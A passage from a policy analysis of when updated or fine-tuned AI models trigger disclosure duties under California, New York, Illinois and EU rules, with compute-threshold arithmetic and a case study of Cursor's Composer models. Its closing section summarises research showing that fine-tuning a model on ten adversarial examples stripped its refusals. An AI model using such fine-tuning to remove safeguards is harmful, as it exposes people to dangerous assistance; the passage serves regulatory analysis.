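The December 2025 version, in which xAI declared that it complied with SB 53, had no test for modified models either, but it did set numerical limits for deployment. A system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. These limits were conditions for release, not for documentation, but xAI would arguably have had to run both tests on every updated model. Neither limit is in the June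 version.

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. In the announcement, Anthropic listed safeguards, protection of model weights, incident response, and capability tiers for several risks, but no test for which modifications to a model are substantial. Anthropic also called for a federal law requiring developers to publish system cards at deployment and update them "if models are substantially modified". The announcement doesn't define that phrase, which also appears in California's law.

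A company that sets no test for which modifications need a report could breach clause (a)(6), because a general promise to evaluate from time to time doesn't obviously describe how it decides. OpenAI and xAI could answer that the clause only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" the subject, and that case-by-case judgment is an approach. A court might accept this, though the clause would then require very little.

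Some companies also keep their more demanding promises in a separate document. OpenAI has made the Frontier Governance Framework its "frontier AI framework" under SB 53 and keeps its Preparedness Framework alongside it. Anthropic has made the same division and says its Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy". A reassessment promise that appears only in a voluntary document probably falls outside SB 53's duty to comply with the framework, although the ban on false statements could still apply to it. The GovAI commentary notes that Google doesn't appear to have split its framework in this way, and a company with one document can't keep its stricter promises outside the duty to comply.

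### Older voluntary tests

Companies had written rules for retesting changed models well before SB 53. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published one. These policies mostly determined when a company would retest a model, not whether it would then publish anything.

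Before 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had the most precise rule. Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one that had a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if it showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risky areas, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A senior company official could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

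Effective compute is the number of training operations, adjusted for improvements in method. If a new technique reaches the same performance with half the operations, each operation counts double, so a model trained with 10^26 of them has an effective compute of 2×10^26. A developer has to estimate this figure from performance because hardware logs don't show it. The usual way is to train a series of models in the same way at different sizes and plot how their scores rise.

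If the score on some test in such a series rises by 4 points whenever training compute doubles, an updated model that scores 8 points higher than its predecessor performs as if its training compute had doubled twice, a fourfold increase. In general, for a gain of *g* points where each doubling is worth *d* points, effective compute rises by a factor of 2^(*g*/*d*). The developer may have used hardly any extra compute to achieve the gain. This measure therefore suits post-training much better than the raw compute count in SB 53 or Meta's framework, since a short, well-targeted round of reinforcement learning can raise the score.

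A weakness of this estimate is that it can give one model different values on different tests. Suppose each doubling of compute is worth 4 points, and reinforcement learning raises a model's coding score by 12 points but leaves its history score unchanged. The update then counts as an eightfold increase in compute on the coding test and no increase on the history test, so the company has to choose which tests count. The estimate also becomes unreliable once models get nearly everything right, because their scores can barely rise any further.

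The six-month rule covered improvements that the compute estimate might miss. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their combined effect. The six-month threshold is crude and doesn't measure how much a model has changed. But an outsider could check at least part of the rule using the dates of system cards, whereas only Anthropic had the curve behind the fourfold test.

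Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant update yet. The old version set out the safeguards each capability level would require and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, which have their own rules on scope, timing, redactions and outside review. Version 3.4, in effect since July, keeps that structure.

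Risk Reports probably describe the overall danger from a company's models better than a series of separate assessments did, and the outside review is an improvement. But the fourfold rule was more useful for finding out whether a particular point release got new tests, because it applied to a change in a single model.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, instead listed the deployments it covered. These included every frontier model that OpenAI planned to deploy externally, and agentic systems (ones that act with some independence) that substantially advanced the frontier of capability. The framework also covered significant changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if these changes meant that earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applied. It covered incremental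 updates and distilled models if they had "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability.

This list covered several things that SB 53 probably doesn't, notably small distilled models and changes in access. But its clause on incremental updates applied only to unexpectedly significant increases, so a large improvement that OpenAI had planned would have to qualify under another item, most naturally as a frontier model in its own right. OpenAI also had to test an update to learn that an increase was unexpectedly significant, so the clause could work only if the company already tested updates routinely.

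### The same update at Google and Meta

In the small update from the previous section, a company applies 10^24 operations of further training to a model trained with 4×10^26. Suppose this time that the training is aimed at laboratory biology and raises the model's score on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments from 30 to 42 percent. Further tests show that the model is still below every level at which the company considers the potential harm significant.

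Under Google's framework, the update probably isn't a substantial modification. It meets the first condition, because 12 points is a material increase in performance. The second condition depends on why Google considered the old version acceptable. If the reason was that the model hadn't reached any of Google's capability levels, that reason still holds for the new version. Google could decide otherwise, but wouldn't have to, if the score was now close to a level, since its test only requires that the increase "could" undermine the justification.

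Under Meta's framework, the same update calls for a report because the model's capabilities have materially increased in biology, one of Meta's three areas. This holds even though the extra computing is negligible and the model hasn't crossed a risk threshold. Meta could still decline by relying on the words "as appropriate", which qualify its list of circumstances.

The change Meta considered important would also have counted as important under Anthropic's old policy. If each doubling of compute added 4 points on the virology test, a 12-point gain would equal three doublings, or an eightfold increase in compute, and Anthropic would have carried out a comprehensive assessment.

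Google's and Meta's frameworks differ more when a company gives a model a tool for running code without changing its weights. Meta names that kind of change as a possible reason for a report. Google normally compares versions after a post-training run, which this change doesn't involve.

SB 53 uses a single phrase for all developers, so if Meta would publish a report for the same kind of update that Google wouldn't, either at least one of them is misapplying the phrase or Meta is doing more than the law requires, which SB 53 encourages. Someone who sees a report from Meta and none from Google can't conclude that Google changed its model less.

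### Should developers write the test?

California let developers write their own criteria as part of what an analysis for the California Assembly called "a very light-touch approach". This has some merit because developers know what an update was meant to improve, have older versions to compare it with, and can run tests on the day training ends. A state agency would have to rely on whatever the company sent it, probably weeks later.

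The other argument is that fixed tests go out of date. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a three-month rule. A later version extended it to six months, and by February 2026 the company had dropped the whole scheme. A legislature that had copied the 2023 version into law would have needed to amend it twice. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) accepted that dangerous models may come to need less computing power to train, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

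One objection to letting developers define a substantial update is that they have the most to gain from a narrow definition. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a newsletter article, argues that companies which write and judge their own rules will weaken them as the commercial stakes rise. It quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the old rules created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities."

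This is good evidence because it comes from someone who worked on the policy, but it only partly applies to SB 53. Anthropic's old policy could require the company to add expensive safeguards or stop if a model crossed a threshold, whereas a substantial modification under SB 53 only leads to a report. Companies should therefore feel less pressure to call an update minor, though one rushing a release may still prefer not to write a report. Calling an update minor is also much easier to get away with under SB 53, because few people outside the company will know that anyone decided whether it was substantial.

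The frameworks published so far support the objection more strongly than the theory does. If developers' knowledge of their models led them to write better tests than a legislature could, we would expect detailed criteria suited to how each company trains its models. Google's framework comes closest to this. OpenAI and xAI know their models just as well, but they wrote nothing that settles whether a given update needs a report.

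The two arguments for self-definition are also weaker than they seem. Developers' knowledge is a reason to let them apply the test, which they would have to do in any case, but not to let them choose what it measures. If fixed tests become outdated, the state should revise them regularly. California already plans yearly recommendations on its definition of a frontier model, and it could review a definition of "substantially modified" on the same schedule.

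The state would find it harder to decide what to put in that definition. A measure of raw computing misses updates made through short, targeted training, effective compute depends on which tests are chosen, and Google's standard requires a judgment that no outsider can repeat. At a minimum, the definition might reasonably fix the point of comparison, as Google and Meta both do, so that a company always measures an update against the last version it reported on.

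The state could also require companies to publish their decisions that an update is not substantial. Posting a line on a web page with the date of the update, the tests the company ran and its reason for the decision would take little effort. Outsiders could then check whether the company follows its own criterion. The company would also be on record, and SB 53 forbids it to make false statements about catastrophic risk. Google's and Meta's sections on disclosure don't promise to publish these decisions.

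## Other state triggers in California, New York and Illinois

A model update can also require a new document under California's AB 2013, passed in 2024. The law requires developers to post a summary of their training data, and it defines "substantial modification". New York and Illinois have since adopted SB 53's trigger almost word for word, including its undefined phrase. Their laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

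### AB 2013 and its definition

AB 2013 covers generative AI, which produces content such as text, images, audio or video. Developers had to post their first training data summaries by January 1, 2026. Since then, they have had to post one before making a new or substantially modified system or service publicly available to Californians, even for free. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), defines a substantial modification as "a new version, new release, or other update" that "materially changes its functionality or performance", and expressly includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning.

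AB 2013's wording doesn't make clear whether a new version or new release must also materially change the system, or whether only an "other update" must. The material-change requirement more likely applies to all three, because otherwise every point release would need a summary, and a bug fix with a new version number would be a "substantial" modification. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in an alert, *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), that the law has no numerical threshold for how large the change must be.

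AB 2013 applies much more broadly than SB 53. It has no compute threshold, so the small distilled model in the earlier table needs a data summary if its developer offers it to the public, even though it apparently needs no transparency report. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the law has no company-size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models.

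The law covers systems and services as well as models. A company that adds a browser to its chatbot without changing the model's weights has arguably made an update that materially changes the service's functionality. It may have to provide a summary even though it has no new training data to describe.

AB 2013 also counts a company as a developer if it substantially modifies someone else's system for public use. The law firm Goodwin warned that this could bring in "a vast array of businesses" that build on the leading models. Alston & Bird, another law firm, said the law could cover products such as shopping assistants and support chatbots. The medical-software firm that fine-tunes another company's model with 10^22 operations owes no report under SB 53, but it would owe a data summary under AB 2013 if it offered the result to patients. It probably wouldn't owe one if only a hospital's medical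 staff used the product, because the statute doesn't treat them as members of the public.

It's less clear what the firm would have to disclose. The statute covers data "used by the developer to train" the system, and it defines training to include fine-tuning, testing and validating. That suggests the firm would have to disclose its own clinical notes. But the summary must also cover the datasets used in the system's "development", which could include the original provider's data, and the firm has no practical way to identify those datasets.

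The main limit of AB 2013 is that it requires documentation of data but not of risk. The twelve required items include the datasets' sources or owners, the number and types of data points, any copyrighted or personal information, the dates of collection and first use, and whether the developer used synthetic data. They don't include test results, dangerous capabilities or safeguards. If a developer used a few thousand synthetic conversations to fine-tune away a model's refusals to help with weapons, it could publish a complete and accurate summary without disclosing that the refusals are gone.

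### Could the definition guide a court reading SB 53?

There is a reasonable case for applying AB 2013's definition to SB 53. California's legislature passed the two laws a year apart to make AI developers more transparent, and courts often read related statutes together when one leaves a term undefined. Developers also have to apply AB 2013's test to the same releases. A company that treats an update as a substantial modification when it posts its data summary would have some trouble explaining why the same update didn't produce a "substantially modified" model under SB 53.

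On the other hand, AB 2013 limits its definitions to its own title of the Civil Code, and SB 53 is in a different code. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) shows that the legislature re-enacted AB 2013's main provision in 2025 with the same trigger. The legislature was therefore almost certainly aware of the older law, yet it left the phrase undefined in SB 53 that same year. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they decide which modifications are substantial enough to disclose, which would be odd if a statutory definition already settled the matter.

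The two laws also have different purposes. Jacqui Irwin, the Assemblymember behind AB 2013, said it would let consumers "compare competing systems and services", according to the law firm Perkins Coie. An update that improves a model's poetry could matter to someone choosing a chatbot but have no bearing on catastrophic risk.

These objections probably rule out adopting the whole definition. A court could still borrow its idea that whether an update is substantial depends on its effect on functionality or performance, not on how much computing it used. That would help with a short, targeted round of fine-tuning, but not much with an added browser or a replaced filter, because AB 2013 covers services and SB 53 covers models.

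### What developers posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is one page for all its systems. It lists publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the total size as trillions of tokens, or fragments of text. For the EU, OpenAI published a *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that covers only that model and its later releases.

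One copy of OpenAI's California page is marked as updated 13 days earlier, and another as updated 17 days earlier. Both describe the data sources in the same words. An update notice alone doesn't show whether OpenAI revises the summary for each release.

Anthropic also posted a summary. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) described OpenAI's and Anthropic's postings as broad and well short of dataset-specific detail. Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to model theirs on these two. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argued that a chatbot appeared to have written Anthropic's entire document and that the company and its peers weren't taking the law seriously. Even if a chatbot did write it, the summary could be accurate, and the missing detail matters more to readers than who wrote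 it.

xAI posted a summary too, which according to Popular AI names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. It's also unclear whether Anthropic and xAI revise their summaries with each release, or whether Google has posted one at all.

A vague summary makes it easier for a company to skip revisions, because descriptions like "publicly available data" and "synthetic data" remain accurate through almost any amount of further training. The company can then argue that the summary for its next release is already on its website. That argument doesn't fit the statute's wording well, since the statute calls for information about the data behind "the" system in question, including when the developer first used each dataset.

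AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. An analysis for the Assembly identified the Unfair Competition Law as the likely route for enforcement, and the Attorney General has since used that law against OpenAI. The state's Justice Department asked for money to monitor and enforce AB 2013.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued Attorney General Bonta on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, amounts to an unconstitutional taking of its trade secrets, and is too vague. In MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Bonta responds that the summaries are commercial speech, factual information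 that helps consumers choose a product.

On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, applied intermediate First Amendment scrutiny, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and, according to Popular AI, hadn't published a decision by November 28. The duty to post summaries remains in force.

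In its appeal over AB 2013, California's training-data law, xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI on this point could also threaten SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Transformer considers the trade-secret and vagueness claims less of a threat to those laws. That seems right for trade secrets, which SB 53 lets developers redact. A vagueness ruling might extend to the other three laws more easily if it concerned the wording on updates, because AB 2013 defines its trigger and they don't.

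### New York and Illinois

| Law | In force | Update that triggers it | What the document covers | Must companies explain their own test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | January 2026 | One that materially changes a system's functionality or performance | Training data | No, the statute has a definition |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A "substantially modified version" of a frontier model | Basic facts, plus catastrophic risk for large developers | Large developers must describe how they "approach" it |
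| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Large developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" it |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, with machine-readable risk summaries | Large developers must describe how they "approach" it, from 2028 |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original act did not require a transparency report, and that the amendment added a requirement mirroring California's. Section 1421 (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026) requires the report before or at deployment of "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The act's definitions (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2026) use California's 10^26 threshold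 and its rule for counting later fine-tuning, but do not define "substantially modified".

The wording about frameworks differs, though. OpenAI and xAI publish no test for modified models. In California, they could call case-by-case judgment an "approach", but it would be harder to present it as a description "in detail" of how they "handle" the subject. Both may therefore need to write a test by January 2027, which Californians could also read.

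New York also gave an office in its Department of Financial Services the job of implementing the act and the power to make rules. Unlike any California agency, the office might be able to issue a binding definition of "substantially modified", depending on how far its rulemaking power extends.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with that office and renew it every two years, or sooner if the information in it materially changes. A new model version wouldn't trigger an early renewal, because the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Illinois has a similar requirement with yearly renewal.

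Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Section 10(c) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the trigger for new and substantially modified models in the same words. But the framework requirement doesn't begin until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). So during 2027, Illinois will require reports on substantially modified models without requiring companies to explain how they identify those models. This gap may not matter much in practice, because large developers will already have frameworks for California.

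For updates, the biggest difference from California's law is the audit requirement. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with section 10, which includes the duty to report on modified models. The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, and must describe any material deviations from the law. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. An auditor could compare the company's releases with its transparency reports and ask why a particular update didn't get one. The auditor will still have to decide what "substantially modified" means, and would probably start from the company's own criterion. California's legislature removed a similar audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

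Illinois also words two definitions differently. It adds "researching" to the purposes for which a developer can give outsiders access to a model without that counting as deployment. A company could therefore share an updated model with university researchers before publishing a report, with less legal risk. The company might also argue that a live experiment on its users was research.

California's definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used", which makes it hard to treat small downstream modifiers as frontier developers. Illinois omits that phrase and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold. The natural reading still excludes the medical-software firm, but the text leaves slightly more room to argue that the original provider's training run also counts toward the threshold. New York kept California's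 wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies that only build applications on others' models aren't covered there.

In Illinois, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for its first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that releases many updates without reports could therefore face the higher maximum.

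In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, John Bailey compares the three states' frontier laws and argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a good reason to leave a compute figure for updates out of the law, but a weaker reason to leave "substantially modified" undefined, since AB 2013 defines an update by its effects and has no number to go out of date.

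### Federal preemption

As of early December 2026, no federal law, executive order or court ruling has displaced any of these state duties. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on December 2 that Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

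The Trump administration has tried other ways to limit state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework calling for a single national standard. The Federal Trade Commission then sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Colorado replaced its act before any court ruled on the lawsuits challenging it.

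The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would affect the triggers more directly. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Requirements to report on modified frontier models seem to count as risk transparency, though the word "new" might exempt duties that states had already enacted. AB 2013's requirement for data summaries probably falls outside all three areas.

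The bill may still change. On November 19 Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, released an outline that would let state laws survive if they are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan hasn't released the full text, but if the final bill had no trigger for modified models, the state triggers would presumably qualify as more protective.

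Illinois has its own way of deferring to federal rules. Its emergency management agency is to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance with equivalent requirements for incident reporting and audits. A developer that declares it will follow one of these complies with the Illinois act "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. The conditions for designation don't mention reports on modified models, so a federal rule that doesn't require them could qualify. "To the extent" is more naturally read as excusing a developer only from duties that the federal rule also covers, though a company following such a rule might claim that it no longer had to publish those reports in Illinois.

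## The EU's one-third compute threshold for companies that fine-tune others' models

A company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model rarely has to produce a report under SB 53, because it has used too little computing of its own. Under the EU's AI Act, the same company can become the provider of a new model and have to produce its own documents. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the binding articles, states that general-purpose models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models" (artificialintelligenceact.eu), but neither the recital nor any article specifies when a modified model counts as new.

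The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* fill this gap with a numerical compute threshold. The Commission issued them on July 18, 2025, about two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models took effect. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and it will base its enforcement on them.

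### The test and its fallback

Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training, the Commission takes that as a sign of such a change.

Developers often keep their models' training compute secret. If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's figure and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. For an original model with systemic risk, the threshold is about 3.3×10^24 operations, a third of the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk (10^25). For any other general-purpose model, it is about 3.3×10^22, a third of the level above which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose (10^23).

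Secondary accounts of this rule can be wrong. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the two fallback figures as the ordinary thresholds, which would cover many modifications that the rule does not.

Accounts also differ on whether a modification below the one-third threshold can ever make a company a provider. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm post on Technology's Legal Edge, says that whether a change is significant is assessed case by case, with a general presumption that it is at one third of the original compute. The European Commission's answers to common questions say that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute.

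The guidelines fit the flexible reading slightly better. They call the figure indicative and list a change in systemic risk as a separate ground, which would be odd if only compute mattered. But they expressly allow exceptions in both directions to the 10^23 threshold and include no such passage for the one-third threshold. A company facing a fine over a modification that used a hundredth of the threshold compute could make a fairly good case by citing that omission and the Commission's own answers.

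The one-third threshold applies only to a company that is separate from the original provider and isn't acting on its behalf. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it can be unclear whether the customer or the developer modified the model. The European Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights, so if the weights never leave the developer's servers, the developer likely counts as the modifier.

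### The arithmetic

The table applies the rule to five modifications. The third uses an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that xAI trained Grok-3 with 4.6×10^26 operations.

| Original model | Modification | Line | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^25, figure known | 5×10^24 | 10^25 | No |
| 3×10^25, figure unknown | 5×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 | Yes |
| 4.6×10^26 (Grok-3, estimated) | 1.2×10^26 | 1.5×10^26 | No |
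| 5×10^24 without systemic risk, figure known | 10^24 | 1.7×10^24 | No |
| 5×10^24 without systemic risk, figure unknown | 10^24 | 3.3×10^22 | Yes |

The first two modifications differ only in whether the modifier knows the original model's training compute. The fallback threshold is almost always lower, and therefore stricter, than one third of the actual figure, because a model with systemic risk has normally used more than 10^25 operations. So a developer that keeps its training compute secret can create duties for its customers. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends using contracts to divide responsibility. A modifier would benefit from asking for the compute figure in the same contract.

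In the Grok-3 example, a third of the original compute is more than California's threshold for a frontier model. A company that used 1.2×10^26 operations to fine-tune Grok-3 would become a frontier developer in California and would have to produce a report there if the change was substantial. It would stay below the EU threshold if it could rely on Epoch AI's estimate of the original compute. Without that estimate, the EU threshold would be 46 times lower. The guidelines accept any estimation method that is accurate, in the estimator's best judgment, to within 30 percent, which is a demanding standard for an outsider estimating the compute of a secret training run.

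It helps to translate the line into data. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Further training of all the parameters on *d* tokens takes about 6*Nd*, so the condition 6*Nd* > 6*ND*/3 reduces to *d* > *D*/3. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the modifier needs more than 5 trillion. A medical-software firm with a million clinical notes of 1,000 tokens each has one billion, and would have to go through them 5,000 times. (The formula leaves out the computing for generating answers in reinforcement learning.)

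The European Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute when a model has more parameters, and it didn't want to discourage people from modifying small models. This justifies scaling the threshold with the number of parameters (*N*), but the threshold also rises with the amount of training data (*D*). If two models are the same size and one was trained on twice as much data, its threshold is twice as high, even though any given fine-tune takes the same compute on both. The Commission could reply that a model trained on more data takes more compute to change, but this argument isn't in the guidelines.

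### Which operations count

The guidelines' annex defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. For a model with systemic risk, or when determining whether a model has systemic risk, it is cumulative and generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The cumulative count includes the compute a company uses to generate synthetic training data, even for samples it discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. Suppose a company uses 8×10^24 operations to fine-tune a model trained with 3×10^25 operations, and another 3×10^24 to generate synthetic examples for the fine-tuning. Its total is 1.1×10^25, which exceeds the one-third threshold of 10^25. If the examples are public, only the 8×10^24 counts, and the company stays below the threshold. The Commission exempts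 public data because it may be impossible to distinguish public synthetic data from other public data. As a side effect, a company near the threshold can lower its count by publishing its synthetic data.

The company doesn't have to count compute used for the original training of the model that generated the examples, for evaluations, or for failed experiments that only taught its staff something. The 30 percent margin matters near the threshold, since a company that reports 9×10^24 may have used as much as 1.17×10^25.

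The guidelines don't explain how to count successive fine-tunes. If one company fine-tunes the 3×10^25 FLOP model three times, using 4×10^24 FLOP each time, every round is below the 10^25 threshold but the total is 1.2×10^25. Adding the rounds together is the sounder reading, because the test concerns how much the modified model differs from the original, and because a company could otherwise avoid the threshold by splitting one training run into three.

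The threshold is harder to apply when different companies fine-tune a model in turn. If each compares its work with the version it received, three companies in a row could each add 30 percent and together more than double the total compute (1.3³ ≈ 2.2) without any of them becoming a provider. Adding all the rounds together would make the last company responsible for training it didn't do and perhaps can't measure. A company that crosses the threshold presumably comes under the separate rule for providers' own updates when it changes the model again.

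### What the new provider has to produce

Recital 109, also at artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the duties of a company that modifies a model to those concerning the modification. The European Commission applies this limit to the duties that all providers of general-purpose models have, but not to the extra duties for systemic risk.

| Duty | When it applies | What it covers | Who sees the result |
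|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Always, with an open-source exemption | The modification | The AI Office, on request |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Always, with an open-source exemption | The modification | Those companies |
| Copyright policy | Always | Data used in the modification | The Act doesn't require publication |
| Summary of training content | Always | Data used in the modification | The public |
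| Notice to the Commission | If the modified model has systemic risk | The modified model and its compute | The Commission |
| Evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | If the modified model has systemic risk | The modified model as a whole | Mainly the AI Office |

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, again with an open-source exemption. For a modification without systemic risk, the public may therefore see only the summary of the new training data, which wouldn't show whether the modified model still refuses dangerous requests.

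If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier meets the threshold, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The notice must state the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain how the company estimated it.

The modifier can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the modified model no longer matches the most advanced models. That might work for a company that had turned a leading model into one that handles only a narrow range of tasks. The company can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats these as ways to reduce a systemic risk that still exists. Releasing the weights openly doesn't help either, because the open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk.

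A modifier could try to use recital 109 to limit the systemic-risk duties too, because the recital refers to providers' obligations without excluding any. But it's hard to see how a company could evaluate only the part of a model it had changed, because a dangerous capability may well come from the original training and the fine-tuning together.

### Cursor's Composer models

When the Commission issued the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach the threshold and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking". A likely case appeared eight months later with Composer 2, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor. Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a March 21 update, The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) cited Cursor employee Lee Robinson as saying that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came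 from the base model.

If Moonshot contributed a quarter of the compute and Cursor three quarters, Cursor used three times the original amount, which is nine times the threshold. A modifier exceeds the threshold when it contributes more than a quarter of the finished model's total compute. For the later Composer 2.5, built on the same base, Cursor says additional training made up 85 percent of the total compute, which is nearly six times the original amount.

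Cursor reported these shares itself. Moonshot's statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), confirms "continued pretraining & high-compute RL [reinforcement learning] training" but gives no figure. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the model's performance to the same two methods.

The compute that legally counts toward the threshold could be lower than the figure Cursor advertises. If Kimi K2.5 has no systemic risk, the narrower definition applies, and Cursor might exclude the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning, because that arguably doesn't contribute "directly" to changing the weights. But Cursor would have to exclude almost 90 percent of its compute to get Composer 2 below the threshold, which seems unlikely given the continued pretraining.

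Composer 2 may have systemic risk even if its base doesn't. The cumulative count includes the compute used to train any weights a company reuses, so on Robinson's figure Composer 2's total is four times that of Kimi K2.5. It passes 10^25 if K2.5 took more than 2.5×10^24. Moonshot developed K2.5 from Kimi K2, which it described as having 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of training data. By the formula above, training K2 alone took about 3×10^24. If these figures are roughly right, Cursor should have notified the Commission, unless Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model.

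Cursor could argue that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model, because it is for coding and the guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks well, such as transcribing speech. But the Commission counts code as text, and a model that can plan and carry out long software projects seems much less narrow than a transcriber. Cursor could also try to show that its training didn't significantly change the model. The Decoder reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding benchmark, against 44.2 for Composer 1.5, but the relevant comparison is with Kimi K2.5.

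It would be harder to argue that Moonshot made the modification. Cursor did the training through a platform hosted by another company, Fireworks AI, under a commercial partnership, and sells the result under its own name. Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute, so Cursor or SpaceXAI would be an ordinary provider of that model rather than a company modifying someone else's.

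### Small fine-tunes that remove safeguards

The compute used to fine-tune a model gives regulators some indication of how much its abilities may have changed, but very little of whether its safeguards have survived. In a 2023 experiment, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues spent less than 20 cents fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten adversarial examples, and the model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakened the safeguards, though less severely.

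OpenAI hasn't published the size of that model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, five passes over ten examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 3×10^16 operations, a hundred-millionth of the fallback threshold for models with systemic risk. A compute threshold low enough to catch a change like this would also catch practically every other fine-tune.

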